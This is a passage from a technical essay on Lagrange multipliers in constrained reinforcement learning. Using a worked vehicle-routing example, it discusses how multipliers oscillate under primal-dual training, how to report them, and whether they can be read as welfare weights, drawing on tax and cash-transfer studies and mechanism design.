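| 14 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.3 | Go and Remain |

Always Stay leaves B 3 below its floor and C 2 below its floor, so their multipliers rise by 0.3 and 0.2 per round. In round 5, Go and Return scores 11.2, while the other two policies score 10. Go and Return gives B twice its floor and C nothing, so B's multiplier falls and C's keeps rising. After round 14 the multipliers return to their values in round 7, and the same eight rounds repeat forever.

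The true multipliers, 1, ⅞ and 0, never appear in the table, and the loop could not stay at them if it reached them. An exact learner follows one of the three corner policies, each of which misses or exceeds the floor of B or C, so the next update moves the multipliers away. The final multipliers therefore depend on when training stops. C's weight is a third of B's in round 11 but larger than B's in round 14. The parties and their guarantees are the same in both rounds, so neither weight measures how much C matters. The final policy also depends on when training stops, and if that is at round 12, the vehicle never leaves the Depot.

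### What averaging recovers

In the repeating cycle of eight rounds, the vehicle follows Always Stay three times, Go and Return three times and Go and Remain twice. The linear programme gave the same proportions of 3/8, 3/8 and 1/4.

B's multiplier never reaches zero in the cycle, so its total change is η times the sum of B's shortfalls. It ends where it started, so the shortfalls add up to zero and B's average is exactly 3. For the same reason, C's average is exactly 2, and only one mixture of the three policies gives both. In general, truncation at zero can only raise a multiplier, so over T rounds

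average shortfall of party i ≤ (final λ_i − initial λ_i) / (η T)

If the multipliers stay bounded, the average shortfall disappears as training continues.

Averaging the multipliers works less well, as a second run with a step of 0.01 shows:

| | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| True multiplier | 1 | 0.875 | 0 |
| Range in the cycle, step 0.1 | 0.9 to 1.2 | 0.4 to 1.0 | 0 to 0.3 |
| Average over the cycle, step 0.1 | 1.05 | 0.70 | 0.11 |
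| Range in the cycle, step 0.01 | 0.99 to 1.02 | 0.82 to 0.88 | 0 to 0.03 |
| Average over the cycle, step 0.01 | 1.005 | 0.85 | 0.01 |

The averaged policy is exactly right with either step size, but the averaged multipliers have an error roughly proportional to the step. With the smaller step, the loop needs 53 updates to enter its cycle instead of 6. The average should also leave out the early rounds, when the multipliers are climbing from zero. Including them by averaging all 14 rounds in the first table gives 0.88, 0.61 and 0.08.

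### Other errors in a learned multiplier

D's floor is slack, so its true multiplier is zero, but its estimated multiplier averages 0.11. The estimate is sometimes positive and never negative, so its average is positive, and random error in the measured shortfalls has the same effect. We should therefore expect small positive multipliers on slack floors. Reducing the step size helps to identify them, because a tenfold reduction lowers D's average tenfold and barely changes B's.

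Random measurement error matters less than systematic error because most of it cancels over many rounds. Under the coin-tossing policy, B's value in a single run has a standard deviation of 1.73. If the designer averages 100 runs per round, the standard error is 0.17, so a typical error moves B's multiplier by about 0.017 per update. If the estimate of B's value is instead always 0.2 too high, the loop settles as if B's floor were 2.8. B's multiplier is still about 1, because the correct multiplier is the same at both floors, but B receives 0.2 less than its guarantee.

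Such errors arise easily because learning algorithms usually estimate values with a second network, and the reward changes whenever a multiplier does. In *Interpreting Primal-Dual Algorithms for Constrained Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Tabas, Zamzam and Zhang (2023) propose learning separate values for the objective and each constraint, then combining them with the current multipliers. For a fixed policy, the combined value is linear in the multipliers, so updating them doesn't make the estimate out of date. Separate estimates also give a designer who must consider several parties each party's value directly.

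An imperfect policy distorts the learned multiplier. Suppose B's floor is 1.5, where the true multiplier is still 1, and the learner never discovers that the vehicle can return from the Far site. It can then give B 3 more only by replacing Always Stay with Go and Remain, which takes 10 from A, so B's multiplier settles around 3⅓. A high learned multiplier may therefore mean that the guarantee requires a large loss elsewhere, or that the learner has not found a way to meet it with a smaller loss.

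The starting values also matter if training is short. The documentation of the software library OmniSafe, in *Lagrangian Methods*, warns that a large initial multiplier or learning rate can lead to low reward, and small ones to constraint violations. If the vehicle's run stops in round 4, the multipliers are 0.9, 0.6 and 0. These look plausible, but the policy at that point gives B and C nothing.

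If a multiplier is still rising after long training, it may be because no policy can meet the floors. With floors of 5, 2 and 3 and a step size of 0.1, the multipliers of B and D would grow without limit, by about 0.015 and 0.009 per round on average. These rates are in the ratio 5 to 3, the same as the weights in the proof that these floors conflict. As the multipliers grow, A's reward counts for less and less in the combined reward.

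### Steadier update rules

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain the oscillation in terms of control engineering. The ordinary update adds up past shortfalls, which engineers call integral control, so the multiplier stays high after the shortfall has gone. They add a term proportional to the current shortfall and a term for how fast it is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) also estimates and compensates for disturbances.

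If training settles at a binding floor, the shortfall stays at zero, so the two extra terms vanish and the multiplier is the accumulated part alone. Before that, the reported multiplier also includes a response to the latest measurement, which is not part of the value of relaxing the floor. No such controller can settle for the vehicle with an exact learner, because no corner policy makes all the relevant shortfalls zero. A neural network can settle because it changes gradually and can randomise.

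Updating the multiplier more thoroughly does not help either. In *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) consider the best multiplier for a fixed policy. The expression to minimise is linear in the multiplier, so the exact answer is zero if the party has a surplus and the largest value allowed if it has a shortfall. They avoid jumps between these extremes by changing the dual objective, and note that rewarding the policy for randomness does not remove the jumps.

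### Regularisation

Researchers often add a term to the problem so that exactly one policy is best for any given multipliers, which makes the dual function differentiable everywhere. A common choice is an entropy bonus, which adds τ times the entropy of the policy's action probabilities to the reward at every step. Entropy measures randomness and is highest when all actions are equally likely.

The weights alone may not recover the policy, and the bonus fixes this. In the first task, with τ = 1 and the true weights, an ordinary solver returns only the coin-tossing policy. A 1% error in B's weight changes the probability of Stay only from 0.5 to about 0.485 and A's value from 5.25 to about 5.19. Without the bonus, the same error changes A's value to 4 or 10.

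But the multipliers now belong to an objective that includes the bonus. In the first task this makes no difference, by coincidence, because the best policy is already as random as possible. Lower B's floor to 1.5, and the best policy chooses Stay with probability 3/4 and Return with probability 1/4. The floors of B and C determine this policy, so the bonus doesn't change it, but B's multiplier falls from 1 to

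λ_B = 1 − τ (ln 3)/6

which is 0.82 for τ = 1 and 0.98 for τ = 0.1. Giving B more would bring the probabilities closer to 1/2, so the larger bonus offsets part of A's loss. C's multiplier happens to stay at ⅞. When fewer floors bind, the policy changes as well. With no floors at all, the vehicle would sometimes leave the Depot just to collect the bonus, at A's expense.

The entropy bonus makes the policy unique but not necessarily the multipliers. With floors of 3.75, 2 and 3, for example, all three floors still bind, although the policy can vary in only two ways. Adding (μ/2) Σ λ_i² to the dual makes the multipliers unique. For two parties with identical rewards and floors, it splits their joint multiplier equally. But each party with a positive multiplier then ends up μλ_i below its floor. In the first task, with μ = 0.1 and no entropy bonus, the multipliers are still 1, ⅞ and 0, but B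 receives 2.9 and C 1.9125. The parties whose floors reduce the objective most per unit therefore fall short by the most.

Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, use both terms and prove that the final policy, not only an average, comes close to the best one. Their argument also bounds the distance from the final multipliers to the unique regularised ones, but not to the unregularised ones. Unlike most earlier results, theirs don't assume that the process can start in any state, which isn't true of a vehicle that always starts at the Depot. The proofs do need Slater's condition. The main results cover finite tables, and an extension covers policies built from a fixed list of features.

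If the algorithm solves each weighted problem almost exactly, the work needed to guarantee an error of at most ε grows roughly as 1/ε², so halving the error takes about four times as much work. If it updates the policy only once per multiplier update, the work grows as 1/ε^3.5, so halving the error takes about 11 times as much, provided the first policy is accurate. On a problem with one state and two actions, an ordinary primal–dual method kept oscillating, while this algorithm reached zero constraint violation and the best objective value.

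*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) shows the tradeoff in the step size η and regularisation strength τ of a similar method. The error shrinks by a factor of 1 − ητ per step until it reaches a residual that grows with η/τ. Reducing τ brings the regularised problem closer to the original one, but it slows convergence, and it raises the residual unless η falls too.

### Weights learned for a curved welfare function

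*FairDICE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) learns welfare weights from a fixed dataset. It maximises a sum of concave functions of the parties' returns, such as their logarithms, without setting floors on those returns. At the optimum, each party's multiplier equals the derivative of that party's function, as in the earlier formula for curved welfare functions. With logarithms, the weight is 1 divided by the party's return.

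Kim and colleagues note that putting these weights into an ordinary weighted sum may not recover the policy, because other policies may score equally well. They then add a penalty for departing from the recorded behaviour and prove that, with this penalty applied to both, the weighted sum and the welfare function have the same unique best policy. The learned weights then describe the policy completely, but only together with the penalty and the data. Different data would generally give different weights for the same welfare function.

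In one test, an agent can walk to three goals, each of which rewards a different objective. Kim and colleagues trained on 300 recordings of random movement:

| Policy | Total return | Evenness of returns (1 = equal) | Sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded behaviour | 0.024 | 0.710 | −16.10 |
| Highest total return | 0.086 | 0.500 | −17.33 |
| Highest sum of logarithms | 0.082 | 0.996 | −10.77 |

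The table doesn't list weights, but the formula gives approximate values. The returns in the last row are almost equal, at about 0.027 each, so each weight is about 37. Equal returns give equal weights even if the goals are at very different distances.

### What experiments report

The most detailed evidence on multipliers comes from safe reinforcement learning, where the constraint is usually a cap on a cost such as collisions. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots on eight tasks. They tried 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10 on each task, then compared the best one with the ordinary update and a proportional–integral update at two caps. They used ten random seeds for each setting, for a total of 2,480 runs.

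The best multiplier varied with the task and the cap, and neither update rule was consistently better. The paper plots the multipliers' paths averaged over seeds, with standard deviation bands. Its main comparison of methods uses returns and costs.

An earlier version of the study looked more closely at stability on four of the tasks, averaging over six seeds. The ordinary update made the multiplier oscillate noticeably, and the proportional–integral rule was steadier. A steadier multiplier did not always mean fewer violations:

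| Task | Best return, ordinary | Time over the cap, ordinary | Best return, proportional–integral | Time over the cap, proportional–integral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 46.99 | 44.7% | 47.82 | 17.3% |
| Goal | 18.76 | 47.3% | never met the cap | never met the cap |
| Button | 5.23 | 24.4% | 4.17 | 26.6% |
| Push | 3.04 | 20.8% | 3.63 | 2.2% |

Time over the cap counts only the steps after the policy first met the cap during training. The earlier version also found that return rose almost linearly with cost on these tasks. When the relationship is linear, the same multiplier fits every point, as in the vehicle example, so a small change in the multiplier can produce a very different policy.

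In the eight-task study, Spoor and colleagues multiply the cost gradient by β, the size of the reward gradient divided by the size of the cost gradient, to make settings comparable across tasks. The multiplier in units of reward is therefore λβ, not the reported λ, and β changes during training. At an exact optimum with a binding cap, the reward gradient equals the true multiplier times the cost gradient, so β equals that multiplier. In theory, the reported λ would then be 1 for every binding cap, however much reward loosening the cap would gain. A designer who wants welfare weights from such software has to record β as well or switch off the scaling.

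Training with fixed multipliers can also miss the intended cost, because one multiplier may give a cost well above the cap and the next almost none. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained policies for a simulated drone at five fixed multipliers. At the loosest of three caps, their costs were 2.27, 2.21, 1.88, 0.08 and 0.00 times the cap. The paper's own method, which adjusts the multiplier during training, reached 0.85 times the cap.

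Some learned multipliers settle. *RAST-MoE-RL* (2025), a study of matching drivers with passengers in ride-hailing, uses the ordinary update to limit how often service falls short. In its plot, the multiplier starts near zero, rises while violations are frequent and then stays in a narrow band. The plot shows one representative run, so it doesn't show whether other seeds would settle at the same value.

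Many studies do not test whether the estimated multiplier is correct. The experiments in *CSPO* (2026) examine final performance, speed of recovery from violations and sensitivity to safety settings on nine tasks, and a method can do well on all three measures without a correct multiplier. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the multiplier "a learned price of constraint violation" but warns that it can oscillate.

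Individual multipliers are harder to trust when there are several constraints. Lim and Yoo (2026) point out in *LOCU* that adding the penalties together hides how the constraints interact. The constraints' gradients may cancel or reinforce one another, and the results become more sensitive to the starting multipliers as constraints are added. Their method instead finds the best small policy change subject to linear approximations of all the constraints. In tests with narrow feasible regions and strongly linked constraints, it met every constraint and lost about 21% of the return, while the other methods lost between 13% and 49% and often violated constraints. The multipliers in such a method measure the trade-off for one small update, not for the floor as a whole, so they should not go into a table of welfare weights.

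### Reporting a learned multiplier

A designer who wants to publish a learned multiplier can take the following steps:

1. **Average over a stated window.** Leave out the initial climb, and compare the first and second halves of the window to check that the average has stopped drifting. Publish the range as well.
2. **Convert to the units of the objective.** Undo any rescaling of rewards, costs or gradients, and state the strength of any regularisation.
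3. **Train with several seeds and publish the spread.** If two parties' multipliers vary but their sum is stable, the parties probably have similar interests, like B and B2.
4. **Measure each party's value on new runs of the policy that will go into use.** Publish the shortfall or surplus beside the multiplier. A large multiplier on a floor with a clear surplus is a sign that training has not finished.
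5. **Move the floor and retrain.** Divide the change in the objective by the change in the floor, separately for a rise and a fall.

The last step is the strongest check because it doesn't depend on the update rule. In the vehicle example with a step of 0.1, the averaged multipliers were 1.05, 0.70 and 0.11. Raising C's floor from 2 to 2.4 and running the loop again lowers A's average value from 5.25 to 4.9. That is a drop of 0.875 per unit of floor, which is the correct multiplier for C. Raising D's floor from 3 to 3.3 doesn't change A's average value, so D's multiplier of 0.11 is an artifact of the loop.

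In real training runs, the designer needs to correct the two results for missed floors before comparing them. Suppose one run gives B 2.8, C 2.1 and A 5.3625. A's value exceeds the true optimum of 5.25 only because B is 0.2 below its floor. Subtracting B's shortfall times its multiplier of 1, and adding C's surplus of 0.1 times its multiplier of ⅞, gives 5.25. The correction uses estimated multipliers, so it is reliable only when the misses are small.

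Noise limits how small the change in the floor can be. If the corrected objective has a standard deviation of s across seeds, and the designer trains n seeds at each of two floors a distance Δ apart, the standard error of the estimated price is

s √(2/n) / Δ

With s = 0.3, n = 10 and Δ = 0.5, the error is about 0.27, too large to distinguish B's shadow price of 1 from C's of ⅞. Doubling Δ halves the error but makes the change more likely to cross a kink. The alternative is to use more seeds. Each of Spoor and colleagues' runs took about 23 processor core-hours, so moving three floors in both directions with ten seeds each would take 60 more runs and about 1,400 core-hours.

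If the finite difference and the averaged multiplier disagree by more than their errors allow, the finite difference is the better estimate of how much the guarantee lowers the objective with this learner. It is still not the exact multiplier. For example, if a learner never finds the way back from the Far site, both methods would give a multiplier of 3⅓ for B.

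## What the weights do and do not say about values

The vehicle's designer promised B at least 3, C at least 2 and D at least 3, but never said how much any of them matters compared with A. The effective weights of 1 for A, 1 for B, ⅞ for C and 0 for D seem to give that comparison. The argument for reading them this way is that a designer who knew B's multiplier was 1 and still chose a floor of 3, when higher and lower floors were available, apparently thought that a unit for B was worth about a unit for A at this point.

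### Inferring priorities from a tax schedule

Economists apply the same reasoning to taxes. The inverse-optimum method, which goes back at least to work by Christiansen in 1977, assumes that the policymaker considers the observed policy the best one and solves for the weights that would make it so. Suppose a benefit worth $1 to a poor person costs the government $1.20, and one worth $1 to a rich person costs $0.70. The costs differ from $1 because people change how much they earn when taxes change. Taking $1 of benefit from the poor would then pay for about $1.71 of benefit for the rich. If the government could do this and chose not to, it must give the poor at least 1.71 times the weight of the rich. Since it didn't move money the other way either, the ratio must be about 1.71.

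Hendren (2020), in *Measuring Economic Efficiency Using Inverse-Optimum Weights*, finds that a less progressive US tax schedule could turn $1 of surplus for the poor into roughly $1.50 to $2 for the rich. Someone who thinks the schedule reflects society's values can conclude that society gives a poor person's dollar 1.5 to 2 times the weight of a rich person's. But the weights are also the marginal costs of transfers, and in an earlier draft, *Efficient Welfare Weights* (2019), Hendren argues that they are useful even to people who disagree with the schedule. On this reading, they are only rates of exchange between dollars for the poor and dollars for the rich. When Hendren uses them to adjust for rising inequality, US growth is 15–20% lower than changes in GDP suggest.

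A multiplier allows the same two readings. B's multiplier of 1 is certainly an exchange rate. It describes the designer's values only if the designer knew the rate, was free to change the floor and was content with the result. The tax literature shows how much depends on these assumptions. In *Positive and Normative Judgments Implicit in U.S. Tax Policy*, Lockwood and Weinzierl inferred weights from US tax policy between 1979 and 2010. They argue that the results either undermine the case for using such weights as moral criteria or challenge assumptions economists routinely make when evaluating welfare.

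An observer who sees only the vehicle's coin-tossing policy cannot determine the weights, because any weights that give the three corners equal scores explain it. If A's weight is 1, D's could be anything from 0 to 2. Knowing the floors as well shows that D's weight is 0.

### Starting from the weights

Saez and Stantcheva (2016), in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights for Optimal Tax Theory*, work in the opposite direction, specifying weights directly from views about justice. They call a tax system optimal if no small, budget-neutral reform increases the weighted sum of monetary gains and losses. The weights don't have to come from a welfare function, so they can express ideas such as libertarianism, equality of opportunity or the relief of poverty. For instance, a government concerned only with poverty could give weight only to people below the poverty line.

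This freedom can make the judgments inconsistent, as Sher (2021) argues in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights Imply Inconsistent Comparisons of Tax Policies*. In an invented example, three people, X, Y and Z, have 5, 5 and 10. Everyone's gains and losses count once, except that X's count double whenever X has less than Y.

| Reform | X | Y | Z | Weighted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5 | 5 | 10 | |
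| Y gains 2, Z loses 1.8 | 5 | 7 | 8.2 | 0.2 |
| X gains 1, Z loses 1.8 | 6 | 7 | 6.4 | 0.2 |
| Y loses 2, Z gains 2.2 | 6 | 5 | 8.6 | 0.2 |
| X loses 1, Z gains 1.4 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0.4 |

Each reform passes the test, but together they lead back to the starting policy. A designer who keeps the floors and base weights fixed avoids such loops, because a single objective then ranks all feasible policies. The multipliers can change from one problem to the next without making the designer's choices inconsistent.

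### What a cash-transfer programme implied

A group may receive priority because it benefits more or because the policymaker favours it. *What Do Policies Value?* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) separates these two reasons for PROGRESA, an anti-poverty programme that Mexico began in 1997. The programme paid poor households an average of 197 pesos a month, about $20, if they attended school and saw a doctor regularly. Officials ranked households by a poverty score based on characteristics such as income, housing and household structure.

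Of 506 villages, 320 chosen at random entered the programme in 1998 and the other 186 in 2000. Björkegren and colleagues compared the two groups to estimate how much each type of household gained in consumption, children's health and school attendance. On average, the transfers raised consumption by about 16% (0.149 in logarithms) and reduced sickness by 0.165 days per young child. They had almost no effect on missed school days.

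The second step finds the weights that best explain the ranking of 7,767 households. The model values a transfer to a household at

weight × (1 + 6.07 × gain in log consumption − 0.48 × change in missed school days − 0.05 × change in sick days)

where the 1 is the value of the transfer itself, whatever its effects. Suppose one household's log consumption would rise by 0.3 and another's by 0.1, with no other effects. The brackets are then 2.82 and 1.61. If the two households have the same rank, the second must have about 1.75 times the weight of the first.

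The table shows the estimates in natural logarithms. A positive number means that the characteristic raises a household's priority or weight.

| Characteristic | Priority in the 1999 ranking | Implied weight, 1999 | Implied weight, 2003 rule | Residents' stated weight, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | 0.606 | −0.174 | 0.062 | 0.065 |
| Income (log) | −0.237 | −0.190 | −0.072 | −0.071 |
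| Each household member | 0.116 | 0.104 | 0.086 | 0.015 |
| Each year of the head's age | −0.020 | −0.016 | −0.001 | 0.004 |
| Head finished middle school | −1.007 | −0.727 | −0.416 | −0.065 |

Indigenous households ranked higher than others, but they also gained much more from the transfers. With equal weights, their priority would have been 1.987, more than three times its actual value in logarithms. The 1999 ranking therefore implies a weight for them about 16% below that of other households. Similarly, in the vehicle example, D receives more than B or C although its weight is zero, because trips that serve the others also benefit D.

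Björkegren and colleagues describe the weights as values consistent with the programme, which need not be the values its designers intended. The officials built their score to approximate a classification by income, not to equalise weighted gains, and they may have had different beliefs about who would benefit. The method also requires the assumption that some characteristics, here details of a household's age and gender composition, affect its gain but not its weight. Without this assumption, weights alone could explain any ranking.

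The estimates also depend on the specification. If welfare is linear in consumption instead of logarithmic, the implied weight on indigenous households becomes positive. A 2022 preprint, *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, used a different method to estimate the gains and a slightly different sample. It found a similar weight on indigenous households, 11.7% below others'. Its estimate of the value of the transfer itself was about 179 pesos of consumption per person per month, compared with 23 in the later version. In the preprint's survey of residents, the weight on indigenous households was lower than on others, though with a wide margin of error. In the 2023 survey, it was higher.

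A CMDP designer avoids some of these problems, because the rewards are inputs to the programme and the multipliers follow exactly. But someone still has to estimate the rewards, and errors in those estimates affect the weights in the same way.

### Weights that change while promises stay the same

Raising B's floor from 3 to 4 lowers C's multiplier from ⅞ to 0, although the designer's promise to C has not changed. C's value rises from 2 to about 2.29 because the extra trips that D now needs also serve C. Reading the multiplier as a measure of commitment would therefore wrongly suggest that the designer had abandoned C.

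The weights describe only the effect of marginal changes. With B's floor at 4, slightly lowering C's floor would not help A at all, so a weight of zero is correct. Similarly, water is cheap where it is plentiful, even though people need it to live. A change in a multiplier is therefore not evidence of a change in values, whereas a change in the floors or base weights would be, because the designer controls those.

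### Floors that express rights

A floor may express a right, such as a minimum level of service that the law guarantees to disabled passengers. Its multiplier then measures the rate at which the designer's objective would improve if the floor were lowered. Knowing that rate doesn't entitle anyone to trade the right away for the improvement.

Fixed weights and fixed floors can lead to different choices when rewards change. Suppose A's reward for Stay rises from 10 to 14. A designer who held fixed weights of 1, 1, ⅞ and 0 would switch to always Stay, which now scores 14 against 10 for the other two corners, and B and C would get nothing. A designer committed to the floors would keep randomizing, so B and C would still receive 3 and 2, and A would receive 6.75. The multipliers would rise to 5/3 for B and 9/8 for C because raising either floor by one unit would now reduce A's reward by more.

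Someone who favours weights can reply that rights have levels, and that whoever set B's floor at 3 rather than 4 must have judged that the extra unit was not worth what it would take from others. This reply is strong when the person who sets the level knows how much others would lose. When a legislature sets the level for every operator in the country, the multiplier for one vehicle is little evidence of the legislature's priorities and no evidence of the operator's.

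The multiplier is still useful to people who treat the floor as non-negotiable. If a taxi could provide B with some of its guaranteed service at a loss to A of 0.6 per unit, the designer should use it, because the vehicle imposes a loss of 1 on A for the same unit. The multiplier helps the designer choose how to honour the right without treating the right itself as tradable.

### Comparing one party's units with another's

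Weights of 1 for B and ⅞ for C rank the two only if a unit of reward means the same for both, and changing B's units changes its weight. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey, 2024) shows that this problem affects ordinary economic practice. Economists judging a price change may average consumers' utilities or the amounts of money that would compensate each consumer. Both methods represent the same individual preferences on different scales, and Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine which scale to use.

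Economists often use money as the common unit, as Saez and Stantcheva do. The weights then compare a dollar for one person with a dollar for another, which is a clear comparison even if people disagree about the right weights. This works less well when the parties' rewards are waiting time, safety and noise, because somebody must first decide how many dollars each is worth.

Another response is to avoid the comparison. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey show that judging a change by the median consumer's compensation, instead of the mean, doesn't require comparing the strength of different people's preferences. A similar rule works for the vehicle. An extra unit for B changes the values of A, B, C and D by −1, +1, 0 and −½. The lower of the two middle numbers is −½, so a median rule rejects the change. An extra unit for C changes the values by −⅞, 0, +1 and +7/16. The lower middle number is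 0, so the rule allows the change. Multiplying any party's numbers by a positive constant can't alter either verdict. However, the rule ignores the size of losses, so it would allow the extra unit for C even if A lost 100.

Comparing one party's multiplier over time is also valid, provided the units stay the same. If B's multiplier was 1 last year and is 2 this year, the marginal loss in the objective from tightening B's guarantee has doubled, whatever those units are.

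### A weight of zero

D's multiplier is zero because its floor is slack, not because D is unimportant or its floor unnecessary. The floor still protects D if other constraints change. If the designer removed C's floor, D's value would fall from 3.375 to its minimum of 3, and its multiplier would rise from 0 to 2. If D had no floor either, its value would fall to 2.5.

However, D's base weight is also zero, so the designer's objective gives no reason to improve D's position beyond its minimum. If D had a base weight of 0.1, its effective weight would be positive even with a slack floor. A reader who wants to know the designer's attitude to D should look at the base weight and the floor, which the designer chose, before the multiplier.

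### Overstating a floor

So far the floors have been honest statements of what each party needs. If B chooses its own floor, it has an incentive to claim more, and the linear programme does not penalise it for doing so. By claiming 3.75 instead of 3, B gains 0.75, while A loses 0.75 and D loses 0.375. By claiming 4.8, the most that the other floors allow, B reduces A to 2.4 and raises its own weight from 1 to 2.

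C could then secure its gain by raising its claim to 3.2, the amount it already receives under the new policy. With claims of 4.8, 3.2 and 3, no party can ask for more without making the floors impossible to meet. The result depends on who claims first, and A, which has no floor, bears most of the loss.

Parties can also misreport their rewards. They gain by exaggerating them under a weighted sum with fixed weights and by understating them under floors. Suppose B reports 5 for each trip instead of 6. The designer must give B a true value of 3.6 to reach a reported value of 3. A loses 0.6, and B's multiplier, measured in its reported units, rises to 1.2.

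Wojtowicz and colleagues give a general test for whether a rule rewards such misreporting. A rule is strategyproof, meaning nobody gains by lying, exactly when it gives each person their favourite outcome from a menu that the person's own report can't change. Given the other floors, B's menu contains the best policy for each floor from 0 to 4.8. B's favourite is the policy for 4.8, but the rule gives B the policy for whatever floor it reports, so an honest B gets less than it could.

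One strategyproof rule is random dictatorship, which picks a party at random and follows its preferences. In the vehicle example, A would always choose Stay, B would choose Go and Return, and C and D would choose Go and Remain. If each party has a one in four chance of being picked, the expected values are 3.5 for A, 3 for B, 4 for C and 4.25 for D. This happens to meet all the floors, but A receives 1.75 less than under the best policy that meets them, and with other rewards the lottery could leave a party below its floor.

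### Fixing the weights and charging for influence

Another way to encourage honesty is to charge parties for the effect they have on others. Curry, Thoma and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Design of Affine Maximizer Mechanisms in Dynamic Settings*, do this for Markov decision processes. An affine maximiser fixes a weight w_i for each party before anyone reports their rewards, and may add fixed bonuses for particular actions. It then follows the policy that maximises the weighted sum of reported rewards plus the bonuses. Each party pays

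(1/w_i) × (the others' best attainable weighted total − their weighted total under the chosen policy)

with the bonuses included in both totals.

For example, suppose all four parties have a weight of 1 and there are no bonuses. Go and Remain has the highest total, 17, of which C receives 8 and the other three receive 9. Without C, the best policy would be always Stay, which gives the other three 14. C therefore pays the difference of 5, which leaves it with 3. The other parties pay nothing, because removing any one of them would leave Go and Remain among the best policies for the rest.

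Now suppose B reports four times its true rewards. Go and Return then has the highest reported total, and B's true value rises from 3 to 6. But B must pay 9, because the others get 5 when they could have had 14. B therefore has a net loss of 3 instead of a gain of 3. Curry and colleagues prove that no party can gain by misreporting, whatever the weights and bonuses, and that no party expects to lose by taking part.

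Under Roberts' theorem, if parties can have any rewards at all and there are at least three possible outcomes, payments can make only affine maximisers strategyproof. A designer who calculates multipliers from reported rewards doesn't fix the weights in advance, so the resulting rule is generally not an affine maximiser, and under the theorem's conditions no payments can make it strategyproof.

Affine maximisers still don't replace floors. In the example, A pays nothing but also receives nothing, and no guarantee protects it. The payments also require parties that can pay and that value money in the same way as rewards, while floors often protect people who can't pay. Weights fixed in advance don't necessarily reflect values either. Curry and colleagues search for the weights and bonuses that best serve a goal such as raising revenue, so a party may get a high weight because that is profitable.

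### Who sets the floors

If parties shouldn't set their own floors, the designer is the obvious candidate to set them, and in many systems already does. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, study how to divide a limited budget of human feedback among people when training a language model on their preferences. In their setup, the application's designer declares the weights. For example, a tutoring application could give more weight to users who prefer guided questions to short answers.

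Ding and colleagues also show that if some division of the budget can meet a floor on every group's average quality of feedback, then there are positive weights, equal within each group, for which at least one of the best divisions does so. A weight and a floor can lead to the same policy but look very different to the public. The vehicle's designer could announce equal weights and then add the floor that raises A's effective weight to 1.3, and people who saw only the announcement would think the parties counted equally.

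Floors are easier to trust if the person who sets them neither benefits from them nor runs the system. A regulator or court can set them according to need, or researchers can survey the public, as Björkegren and colleagues did with 429 Mexican residents. But a regulator may not know how much a floor takes from the other parties, and survey answers can change with the sample and the questions, as they did between the two surveys of residents.

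### Using the weights in a review

Björkegren and colleagues' "value audit" compares the values implied by a policy with those its designers or the public profess. A review body could do the same for a CMDP. It would need the multipliers, their units and valid ranges, and a set of declared weights from a source other than the solver, such as a statute, a survey or a published commitment.

Suppose the vehicle's operator has declared that A, B and C count equally and D counts half as much. C's effective weight of ⅞ and D's of 0 then look too low. Subtracting one list from the other doesn't show what to change, because some of the difference may come from a slack floor or a right. It is more useful to apply the declared weights to the full effect of raising each floor by one unit:

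- **B's floor:** B gains 1, A loses 1 and D loses ½, so the net effect is 1 − 1 − ¼ = −0.25.
- **C's floor:** C gains 1, A loses ⅞ and D gains 7/16, so the net effect is 1 − ⅞ + 7/32 ≈ +0.34.

By the operator's declared values, C's floor is too low and B's is too high. The review body can then ask who accepts the difference. If B's floor is a legal right, the operator can say so and leave it unchanged. If nobody can give a reason for keeping C's floor at 2, the operator should raise it.

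The declared weights may also be wrong. The net effect of raising C's floor stays at 0.34 until the floor reaches 8, where the vehicle always goes out and remains, and A gets nothing. If the operator objects to that result, it doesn't believe that fixed weights describe its values, and A needs a floor too. The review body can therefore use the comparison to revise the declared weights as well as the floors.

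If everyone agrees to raise C's floor to 3, A's value falls from 5.25 to 4.375, B's stays at 3, C's rises from 2 to 3 and D's rises to about 3.81. The multipliers stay at 1, ⅞ and 0 because the new floor is within the range where they are constant. C's weight is unchanged even though C is better off, so the review body should judge the revision by the parties' values, not by whether the weights have moved closer to the declared ones.
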